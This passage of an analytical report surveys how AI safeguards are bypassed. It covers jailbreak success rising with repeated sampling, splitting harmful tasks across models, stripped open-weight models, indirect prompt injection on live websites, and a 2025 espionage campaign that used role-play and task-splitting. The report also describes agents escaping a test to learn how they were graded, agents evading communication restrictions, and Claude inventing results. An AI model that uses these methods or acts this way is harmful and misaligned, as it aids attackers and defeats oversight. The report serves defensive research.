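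They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, superficial changes to the wording worked less often on the first try than suffixes written by a specially trained model, but had overtaken them by the fifteenth. A developer whose tests allow only one try can therefore focus on the wrong threat.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In tests on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand tries. Biroli's explanation is that fewer requests have a *p* extremely close to zero than a beta distribution implies, so after many tries the share of requests that still fail shrinks faster than a power law predicts. An alternative curve, fitted to results from up to 100 tries, predicted the share that would still fail after up to 10,000 tries to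 within a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to much faster, exponential growth. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. Once only the hardest request in a set is left, the curve has to follow the formula for a single request, whatever the wider pattern. This seems mathematically right, and it means that researchers can't learn much about the very hardest requests from a benchmark of a few hundred.

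The criticism also fits the earlier finding that forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. But most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to a model's internal numbers, which an outsider can't do to a closed model. A smaller test with altered text showed the same structure, but nobody has yet checked for it in the leading commercial models. All three studies imply that a low success rate on the first try is a poor guide to the rate after a thousand tries.

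### How many of the successes are real?

An automated judge is also more likely to make at least one mistake as the number of tries grows. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful. After 100 answers to one request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, by the same formula as before. A study could then report a success rate of 63% for a model that had never produced anything harmful.

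Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much this can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without changing the wording, and judged the answers in several ways:

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
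| A language model following StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | about 42% |

The first method counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even an incoherent one, and some of the answers were incoherent. If the stricter methods are about right, the apparent 100% was at least twice the true success rate. But when the team sent each request to this model only once, all three automated methods gave a success rate of 0%, so repeating the requests had a large effect even by the lowest estimate in the table.

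Two widely used judges differed even more in Biroli's experiments. In a blind review of one small model's answers, people agreed that 79% of the answers flagged by HarmBench's own judge were harmful, but only 14% of those flagged by another judge, Granite Guardian. Biroli repeated the main forecasts with the stricter judge and they were about as accurate, so the curve's shape is more reliable than its height.

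The 2024 results are less exposed to this problem because people reviewed the flagged answers. However, they counted an answer as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if it was incomplete. This standard is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the headline rates do not measure how often an attacker would get a complete and accurate answer.

### Splitting up a harmful task

A student whose school's AI assistant refuses to write essays could instead ask it to suggest an argument, explain two sources, outline a structure and improve a clumsy paragraph. The assistant should help with each of these requests, but the answers together may amount to most of an essay. A filter that checks one request at a time has no reason to block any of them, because only the combination breaks the rule.

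A stricter filter would do more harm than good here because it would also block honest students. Lowering *p* doesn't help either, because the assistant is working correctly when it answers.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a version of this attack that uses two models. Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2021 agenda. The attacker has access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that mostly complies. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one.

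In their main experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which a criminal might slip into software that other people use. The capable model wrote an ordinary, secure program, and the weak model then added the flaw. The test had 300 cases, with three possible flaws for each of 100 programming problems, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused.

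| Weak model | Best result alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The "alone" figures include a test in which the weak model did both parts of the split task. The attacker therefore gained from using two models with different strengths, not just from splitting the work. The paper features the pair with Llama 2 70B, which showed the largest gain. With Mixtral, the gain was only six percentage points.

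Jones and colleagues expect the danger to grow as both kinds of model improve. Their results support this more clearly for the weak model. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and less capable model, lowered the success rate with Llama 2 70B only from 42.7% to 39.0%, whereas replacing Llama 2 70B with the 13B version lowered it to 4.0%. Decomposition is therefore partly a result of open-weight models, whose refusals anyone can remove by fine-tuning.

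The researchers also automated the splitting of tasks that a person would find hard to divide. The weak model proposed related but harmless problems, the capable model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the original task. Together, the two models produced hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either did alone.

This method has limits. The capable model may refuse to help if the difficult part of a task is recognisably harmful, and someone who could do the whole task alone has little use for the models. The study also used synthetic security problems, and no security professional checked the results. Still, it shows that testing each model separately can miss a danger that appears only when people use them together.

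*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) provides a more systematic test. Its questions must be too difficult for weak models without safeguards, and capable models must consistently refuse them. Otherwise, an attacker could get the answer from one model without splitting the question. On this benchmark, decomposition helped attackers more than earlier methods did, and detectors that examined one prompt at a time had trouble noticing it.

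### Watching accounts over time

If single requests reveal too little, a company can look at everything an account has sent. Researchers call this stateful detection because the system keeps a record of earlier queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed it for image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier typically sends it a long series of almost identical pictures, which an ordinary customer has little reason to do, and uses the replies to decide what to change next.

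Their system converts each picture *x* into a short list of numbers E(x), arranged so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. It then finds the *k* most similar pictures that the same account has recently sent, x₁ to xₖ, and calculates the average distance:

d(x) = [ ‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(xₖ)‖ ] / k.

If d(x) falls below a threshold, the company closes the account. The attacker has to open another to continue, so Chen and colleagues measured the defence's strength by how many accounts an attack used up.

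This should work fairly well against repeated sampling, since thousands of versions of one request form a conspicuous cluster. But many honest customers also send similar queries. A shop might use the same instructions for ten thousand product descriptions, and a person who gets an unhelpful answer will often rephrase the question. The 2019 system's threshold would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, which is about 1,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million queries daily. The researchers acknowledged that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

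A company can reduce false alarms by flagging only very similar queries, but it will then miss more attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these systems, so tuning can't entirely remove the trade-off.

Storing queries also puts users' privacy at risk. Chen and colleagues stored the short lists of numbers instead of the pictures, partly for this reason. Chat records are probably more sensitive than the small pictures in their experiments, because people ask assistants about their health, work and relationships. A monitor may also need the actual text to work out what somebody is trying to achieve.

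The more basic weakness is that one person can have many accounts. The 2019 defence assumed that an attacker would need something like a valid phone number or credit card to open each new account. Later systems addressed this problem by comparing queries across all accounts, but that requires keeping everyone's records together. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) still found that adaptive attacks defeated both kinds of system, including the 2019 defence, almost every time.

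Those experiments were on classifiers, so they don't prove that account monitoring will fail for chat assistants. Even a defence that an expert can beat may stop less determined attackers or make them spend more. In the 2025 benchmark of covert misuse, stateful defences also showed promise against decomposition.

Decomposition is nonetheless harder to detect than repeated sampling. The parts of a task may not be similar, so a system that looks for similar queries may miss them. A monitor has to infer a purpose from requests that each have an innocent explanation. In the two-model attack, the capable model's provider may receive only a request for an ordinary program, while the harmful step happens on the attacker's own computer. The account's query records would then contain no evidence of that step.

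### Assumed away, or the right variable?

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that companies might be able to defend private models against limited-query attacks, citing the 2019 study of stateful detection, which Carlini co-wrote.

The agenda treated the number of queries as something the company had to restrict, by detecting an attack and closing the account. It seems too harsh, then, to say that the agenda assumed repeated sampling away, even though its hopeful case was a small number of queries and later attackers sent thousands. The agenda said only that a defence might be possible, and the study it cited did not assume that attackers would limit themselves. A reader who applied the idea of limiting queries to a chat assistant would have asked how the success rate grows with the number of tries, which Hughes and colleagues measured three years later.

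The agenda left out the randomness that makes repeated sampling easy. An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. The agenda addressed attacks that use each reply to plan the next query, which repeated sampling does not require. It also did not discuss how to enforce a query limit when attackers can cheaply open more accounts. But it identified the constraint that the attacker escapes, so the grade is "covered by a general principle".

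Decomposition is a harder case. The agenda's main advice on misuse was to develop anomaly detectors with a low false alarm rate, so that the people reviewing alarms would not start to ignore them. That concern applies directly to account monitoring, but an anomaly detector is useful only if misuse looks unusual, and decomposition is meant to make each request look normal. The agenda also recommended scanning models for hazardous capabilities, but Jones and colleagues showed that such a scan can miss what two models can do together.

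These gaps make a reasonable case for grading decomposition "assumed away", but "touched on in passing" is fairer. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that detection could become especially difficult if malicious users used machine learning to evade it. Using a weak model to generate harmless-looking subtasks is a good example. Their appendix also described hazards that appear only when the parts of a system are combined, though it did not apply this to an attacker who combines models from different companies. The agenda did not say that a detector must examine one query at a time, and the work it cited examined many. The grade is no higher because none of its research directions covered how to recognise a harmful task from harmless pieces.

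## Which of these attacks mattered most in practice?

All four attacks work in the laboratory, but that does not show that criminals use them or that they have hurt anyone. Before an attack matters in practice, someone usually shows that it works on a product in real use, attackers try it on strangers, and an investigator confirms that it caused damage. By late 2026, the four attacks had reached very different stages of this process, and not all of them had come to dominate.

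Closed models are also probably overrepresented in published cases of misuse. A company that sells access to a closed model can see what its customers do with it, and some companies publish the worst cases. Nobody keeps such records when a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

### Models shared and sold without safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", "heretic" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "Abliterated" refers to a method that grew out of a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part tampers with the model without fine-tuning it, so the count is not limited to models that somebody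 trained further.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.27 million public model repositories on the website in November, so the tagged models, though numerous, would be roughly 0.2% of the total. The count also measures supply rather than how many people use the models for crime.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down a model whose creator had explicitly marketed it for offensive hacking. Another stripped version of the same model, by the same creator, stayed up. The creator claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

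Both were versions of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It made this issue much more pressing because it is far more capable than gpt-oss, whose limited ability had reduced the danger from a stripped version in 2025. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 good enough at exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

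Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous for public release, succeeded in 56. On a second test, which required full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero on that test.

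The model's safeguards did little to restrain this ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether cost about $1,200, and the model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Attackers may not bother to remove the safeguards if simple techniques work most of the time.

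Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in closed models, so its assessment needs support from other sources, and there is some. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking ability. Open models had also been catching up before GLM-5.3 appeared. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put two earlier open models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, released in June, with a closed model released in February.

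Criminals can also pay someone else to run an unrestricted model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus on a hacking forum, advertised at $35 to $75 a month. When Sophos researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control another person's computer, it supplied source code, which they did not run. They thought, with low confidence, that the service used Qwen, an open-weight model family from Alibaba.

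The seller offers Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. This makes commercial sense because a company can fix a jailbreak but cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded. But Sophos could not verify the advertisement's other claims, and similar services sometimes rely on special instructions to a model instead of changed weights.

People who publish stripped models, or tools for making them, don't accept that a missing safeguard implies a bad purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool called Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to the Chinese-language news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that distributing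 these models freely creates obvious risks, but accepts that they help security professionals investigate weaknesses. Weidmann may well be right about most users, but a small number of criminals can still do a lot of damage.

It is hard to say how much damage they have done. Lambert had argued that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He reconsidered this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) at the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October". He largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. His main argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

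Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that AI has been able to help with scams for several years without completely changing how attackers work. He also expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for attackers and block them. If he is right, the most serious misuse of stripped models is the least visible, so the shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

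The users of these models are among the people at risk. Düzgün found five malicious models on Hugging Face, with a total of 2,428 downloads, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that all five were advertised as uncensored. Two carried a hidden program for controlling the user's computer. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. Düzgün counts more than 2,400 victims, but a download does not necessarily mean an infection. The two models with the hidden program accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and their creator added the command that launches it only the day before Düzgün published.

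### Instructions planted for agents

Those three models came with harmful instructions in their own files. Indirect prompt injection more often relies on outside content, and it has worked on live products since the 2023 demonstration on Bing Chat. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (August 2026) described a typical example in Amazon's coding assistant. If a user opened a project folder with planted content and sent the agent a message, the content could make the agent leak sensitive data.

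The word "hijacked" covers several kinds of attack, though, so reports of hijacked agents need careful reading. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could forge a user's click to make the assistant read the user's email and calendar. The attack required no planted text and relied on an ordinary software flaw, since the assistant never checked whether the click was real. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that another attack from the same month, on ChatGPT's tool for building agents, relied on a phishing link.

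The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 raises the same problem. The thieves hijacked an AI tool, but an intruder can do that with either a stolen password or planted text. The case should not count as prompt injection unless investigators establish that the thieves used planted text.

There is better evidence of real-world attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their sites, and hid instructions where human visitors would not see them. In one campaign, the attackers imitated software documentation and told coding agents to pay them $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. In the other, they imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, and told agents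 to treat the fake site as the genuine one.

Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 language models. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate, but only when they could not compare it with the real one. These tests took place in a closed environment, and Mascellino reports no victims outside them. The first site also tried to cheat human programmers, so its owners may have seen agents as additional targets for an old scam.

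Some attackers have used prompt injection to protect their malware. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put a prompt about nuclear weapons into a malicious script. The group presumably hoped that the prompt would make an AI tool stop analyzing the script. If so, the attack exploits safety training, because a model that refuses to discuss nuclear weapons may also refuse to finish examining the file.

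Criminals also seem to be putting effort into the method. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that they were developing tools for it. A month earlier, the security company ESET had identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). But a malicious tool can do harm through its own code, so this rise doesn't measure the number of injections.

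Agents can also be misled by neglected documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 domains whose guidance files for AI models contained unclaimed references, which criminals could have exploited. It also reports that agents had installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. This is similar to injection because the agent acts on text that its user never checked. The findings suggest that companies are exposed even if few attackers have exploited this so far.

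### A campaign that split up its work

The best-documented harm comes from a decomposition attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At one technology company, the group had Claude search databases and sort the stolen information by its value to an intelligence service.

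The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people mostly chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

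The operators also used role-play, which Anthropic called "the key" to getting Claude to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. A request to scan a network is more believable from someone who says they are a security tester, and decomposition makes the story easier to maintain because no single copy of the model sees the whole operation.

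At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second. These requests carried out the intrusion and were not repeated sampling, where an attacker keeps trying variations on something the model has refused. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group, which is some support for monitoring accounts over time. But the detection came too late to prevent the successful intrusions, and Anthropic needed another ten days to work out the full extent of the operation.

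Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

Almost everything known about this case comes from Anthropic, which could see only the use of its own model and did not name the victims. MITRE, which catalogues attackers' methods, lists the campaign and mentions the separate tasks and the false identities, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account. Anthropic's evidence is still better than a laboratory result, because the company had the attackers' actual requests and contacted the affected organisations.

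One campaign does not show that decomposition is common. Anthropic later examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that skill at orchestrating AI now distinguished dangerous users better than technical knowledge did, which fits the 2025 campaign. But according to Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI for a simpler purpose, making offensive tools such as malware.

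Anthropic's later case studies are no better as a guide to how often attacks happen. The company chose the most notable and novel cases for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and warned that they "aren't typical misuse", as quoted by WDBO. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that one was a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations.

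### Little sign of attacks with images

None of the campaigns described above depended on a jailbreak image. The hidden instructions on the websites Zscaler found were text, and so were the false identities in the 2025 spying campaign. The evidence for jailbreak images comes from researchers, who have made them work on both open and commercial models.

Criminals have good reasons to prefer other methods. Pictures optimised for one model rarely work on others, and models often misread coded pictures. Someone with a model stripped of its refusals needs neither. The lack of public cases is not conclusive, because a successful jailbreak leaves no victim to report it and the company may not notice. Still, images look like the least important of the four attacks so far.

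### Familiar attacks, and incidents without an attacker

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

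This is the best official evidence that open-weight models matter to real attackers, although it does not show that anyone had to remove safeguards first. It is also consistent with the 2025 spying campaign, which relied overwhelmingly on publicly available hacking tools, with Claude contributing the ability to run them quickly and at scale. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a later theft, by a criminal using a team of AI agents, that was also remarkable for its speed. An attacker who wants speed needs a capable model that will cooperate, and has several ways to get one.

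In many of the best-known agent incidents of 2026, nobody attacked the AI system. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the most prominent one, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was being graded. Some other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. Nobody had planted instructions for any of these agents or removed their safeguards.

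Kapoor and Narayanan observe that AI safety researchers have largely treated these incidents as alignment failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly secured test allows an agent to misbehave but does not explain why it does. Under either explanation, the incidents should not count as evidence for any of the four attacks.

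Decomposition has the best evidence of harm, but stripped models probably matter more overall. Anyone can download them, using them leaves no records with a company, and they can serve as the cooperative model that some decomposition attacks need. This is a judgement about likely scale, whereas the ranking below is based only on the strength of the public evidence.

| Attack | Furthest stage with good evidence | Best evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
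|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak queries | Confirmed harm, for decomposition only | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets in 2025 | Role-play also helped, and nearly all the facts come from one company |
| Stripped models | Wide distribution and sale to criminals | More than 6,500 tagged models on one website, and a paid service on a hacking forum | Availability does not show how much damage resulted |
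| Instructions planted for agents | Attempts in the wild | Two campaigns on live websites, and a prompt hidden in real malware | The payments happened in a security company's own tests |
| Jailbreak images | Laboratory success, including on commercial models | Researchers' tests | No link to any of the criminal or spying campaigns above |

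## Could these attacks have been foreseen in 2021?

Once an attack is famous, it is easy to find older work that seems to predict it. A fairer test is whether a well-read researcher could have pieced the attack together from work public by October 2021, the month after the agenda came out, without knowing which pieces would turn out to matter. The case that an attack was foreseeable is strongest where it builds on ideas that the agenda's authors had cited or worked on themselves, and there are several such ideas.

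### Retraining a model for harm

In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. They made separate versions for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism, and each could write new propaganda in that style. The next year, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the same institute found that GPT-3 could do this without fine-tuning, from a few examples in the prompt. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's control over access gave good protection, and worried more about copies that nobody controlled.

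Neither study removed any safeguards, because GPT-2 had no safety training and the GPT-3 work relied on prompts. A more relevant result came in June 2021, when Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI changed how GPT-3 answered sensitive questions by fine-tuning it on only 80 short texts. They were trying to improve its behaviour, and they succeeded. A reader could have asked how many texts it would take to reverse the change. (The later answer, from the 2023 experiments on a different model, was about ten.)

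Accidental loss of safety training also had a precedent. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. But researchers in October 2021 had no target to test, because no developer had yet released a chat model with thorough safety training.

### Words inside pictures

OpenAI released CLIP, the vision encoder that many later chat models used, in January 2021. In March, a team at the company reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on it. They called this a typographic attack, and it required only a pen and paper. CLIP had read the word correctly but given it too much weight, so the attack resembles the coded pictures of 2026 more than tiny changes to pixels. However, CLIP only matched pictures with captions, so the worst result was a wrong label.

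Hendrycks and his co-authors knew about CLIP. An early version of the agenda cites it and gives an example of a capability that people discovered after release, which was that users got better pictures from it by adding a phrase to their request. The bibliography does not include the research on the typographic attack, although Schulman's colleagues at OpenAI had published it six months earlier.

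Spammers had been hiding words in pictures for much longer. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced an example of image spam, in which the sender puts the advertisement in a picture designed to get past automatic filters. They pointed out that the spammer makes such a picture from scratch rather than altering an existing one.

The design of the later vision-language models was also public. In June 2021, researchers at DeepMind described Frozen, a system that fed pictures into a language model whose weights did not change. They trained the vision encoder by calculating gradients back through the language model. An attacker could have continued this calculation back to the pixels, which is essentially what the 2023 attacks did to MiniGPT-4.

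### Orders from the wrong person

Indirect prompt injection resembles older problems in computer security. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate its own authority from the user's. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. An email assistant that obeys a planted message misuses its owner's authority in much the same way.

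SQL injection, which hackers described publicly in 1998, works by getting a database to treat data as commands. When a programmer builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type text that becomes part of the command. The standard remedy is to send the command and the data separately, but language models have no equivalent.

Researchers had also planted text in the input of language systems. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each paragraph used to test 16 question-answering systems, and the average score fell from 75% to 36%. In 2019, Eric Wallace and his colleagues found "universal triggers", short strings that changed a model's behaviour whatever text accompanied them. Some made GPT-2 produce racist text. These attacks caused errors or offensive output, but none made a system carry out an instruction.

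The closest precedent involved voice commands. Gilmer and colleagues imagined an attacker who uses a voicemail or a television advertisement to make a home assistant unlock a security system or buy something. They admitted that this required some extra assumptions, such as a device that does not confirm the command aloud. They also cited experiments by Nicholas Carlini and others, who made sounds that people could not understand but devices accepted as commands. Carlini had therefore published work in 2016 on an attack similar to prompt injection, five years before he co-wrote the agenda.

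In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement that deliberately triggered Google's home speakers and made them read out a description of its hamburger from Wikipedia. The speakers correctly recognized the command and carried it out, although it came from someone with no right to give it. Indirect prompt injection works the same way, with a web page in place of the television.

### Guessing until something works

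Security engineers have long judged a password by how many guesses it can withstand. In 1979, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson reported that fairly simple searches had found 86% of 3,289 collected passwords. Websites began locking accounts after several failed guesses, so attackers tried one common password on many accounts instead. If a developer limited queries to an AI model, attackers would probably spread their queries across many accounts in the same way.

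Machine learning researchers had also tried guessing. Gilmer and colleagues used the handwritten digits that Madry's team had trained a network to recognise very well. They drew a randomly placed line across each picture, which left the digit readable to people. The attacker needed no knowledge of the network and tried another line whenever one failed. The median number of tries needed to fool the network was six. If every picture had been equally vulnerable, each try would have had about an 11% chance of success, since 1 − 0.89⁶ is roughly 50%. The repeated-sampling jailbreaks of 2024 used the same method with harmful requests instead of digits.

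The same paper describes an even simpler attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered examples until the system gets one wrong. The researchers found people doing this for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They also cited work on an artificial dataset where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

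Chat models' answers also vary randomly, so repeating a request can produce a different result. In July 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that Codex, a model that writes programs, solved 28.8% of a set of problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each, a method they called repeated sampling. The early version of the agenda cites their paper. A reader could easily have inferred that repeated attempts would also make a harmful answer more likely.

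Decomposition had a good precedent in database security. Suppose a database blocks queries about any one person's salary but allows queries about group totals. A user learns that the 20 people in a department earn a total of $1,250,000, and that the 19 who are not its manager earn $1,130,000. The user can then work out that the manager earns $120,000, using only allowed queries. In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that such combinations can defeat rules that block queries about very small or very large groups.

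### What other lists contained

The 2021 agenda cited three other lists that included some of the same threats. The same five grades can be applied to all of them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered how people might misuse AI over the following five years. Its 26 authors included Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the agenda. They did well at anticipating attacks that rely on repeated attempts. They noted that an attacker can use VirusTotal, a website that checks files with more than 60 security tools, to test many variants of a malicious program and find which best evades detection. They also observed that the scale of mass phishing makes it profitable despite very low success rates.

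The report's appendix comes surprisingly close to anticipating harmful fine-tuning. One of its questions is whether researchers could prove that a system's goals stay constant when adversaries try to change them, and it also discusses chips that would stop working if somebody tampered with them. A reader who applied the first question to a model with published weights would have thought of fine-tuning fairly quickly. Harmful fine-tuning therefore narrowly qualifies as "covered by a general principle", though participants at the workshop behind the report were sceptical about such proofs for complex AI systems.

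Brundage and colleagues were less successful at foreseeing planted instructions. In one of their stories, a woman who manages a security robot sees an online advertisement for model trains, which software has tailored to her interests. She opens a brochure from the shop, and it installs a program that steals her password. The attackers can then sell control of the robot. They did not consider that planted text might deceive the robot directly, rather than the woman. They do mention poisoned data and altered road signs, so the threat is "touched on in passing".

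Gilmer and colleagues had a narrower subject, inputs that cause mistakes, so they missed fine-tuning, which changes the model, and decomposition, which doesn't require a mistake. They matched the agenda on optimised jailbreak images and did better on the other three attacks. Their experiment with lines is enough for the grade "named", because a reader could have repeated it on any system that accepts queries. The voice assistant almost deserves the same grade, but their framework treats success as a labelling error, whereas an injected agent usually understands the text correctly, so "covered by a general principle" is the safer grade.

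The third list is the security chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues at Stanford published a month before the agenda. It includes function creep, in which a model is so easy to adapt that people use it for purposes its developers did not foresee. The chapter thus identified the weakness that harmful fine-tuning exploits. It also warned that models which handle several kinds of input may have a larger attack surface, since attackers can exploit inconsistencies between the inputs. That warning fits a model that refuses a request in text but accepts it as a picture.

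One of its examples of function creep was adversarial reprogramming, a 2018 technique that adds a pattern to a classifier's inputs so that the classifier performs a different task, such as counting squares. The attacker takes over what the system does, as in prompt injection, but doesn't plant anything for an unsuspecting user.

| Attack | The 2021 agenda | Brundage and colleagues | Gilmer and colleagues | *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, security chapter |
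|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Touched on in passing | Covered by a principle (narrowly) | Absent | Covered by a principle |
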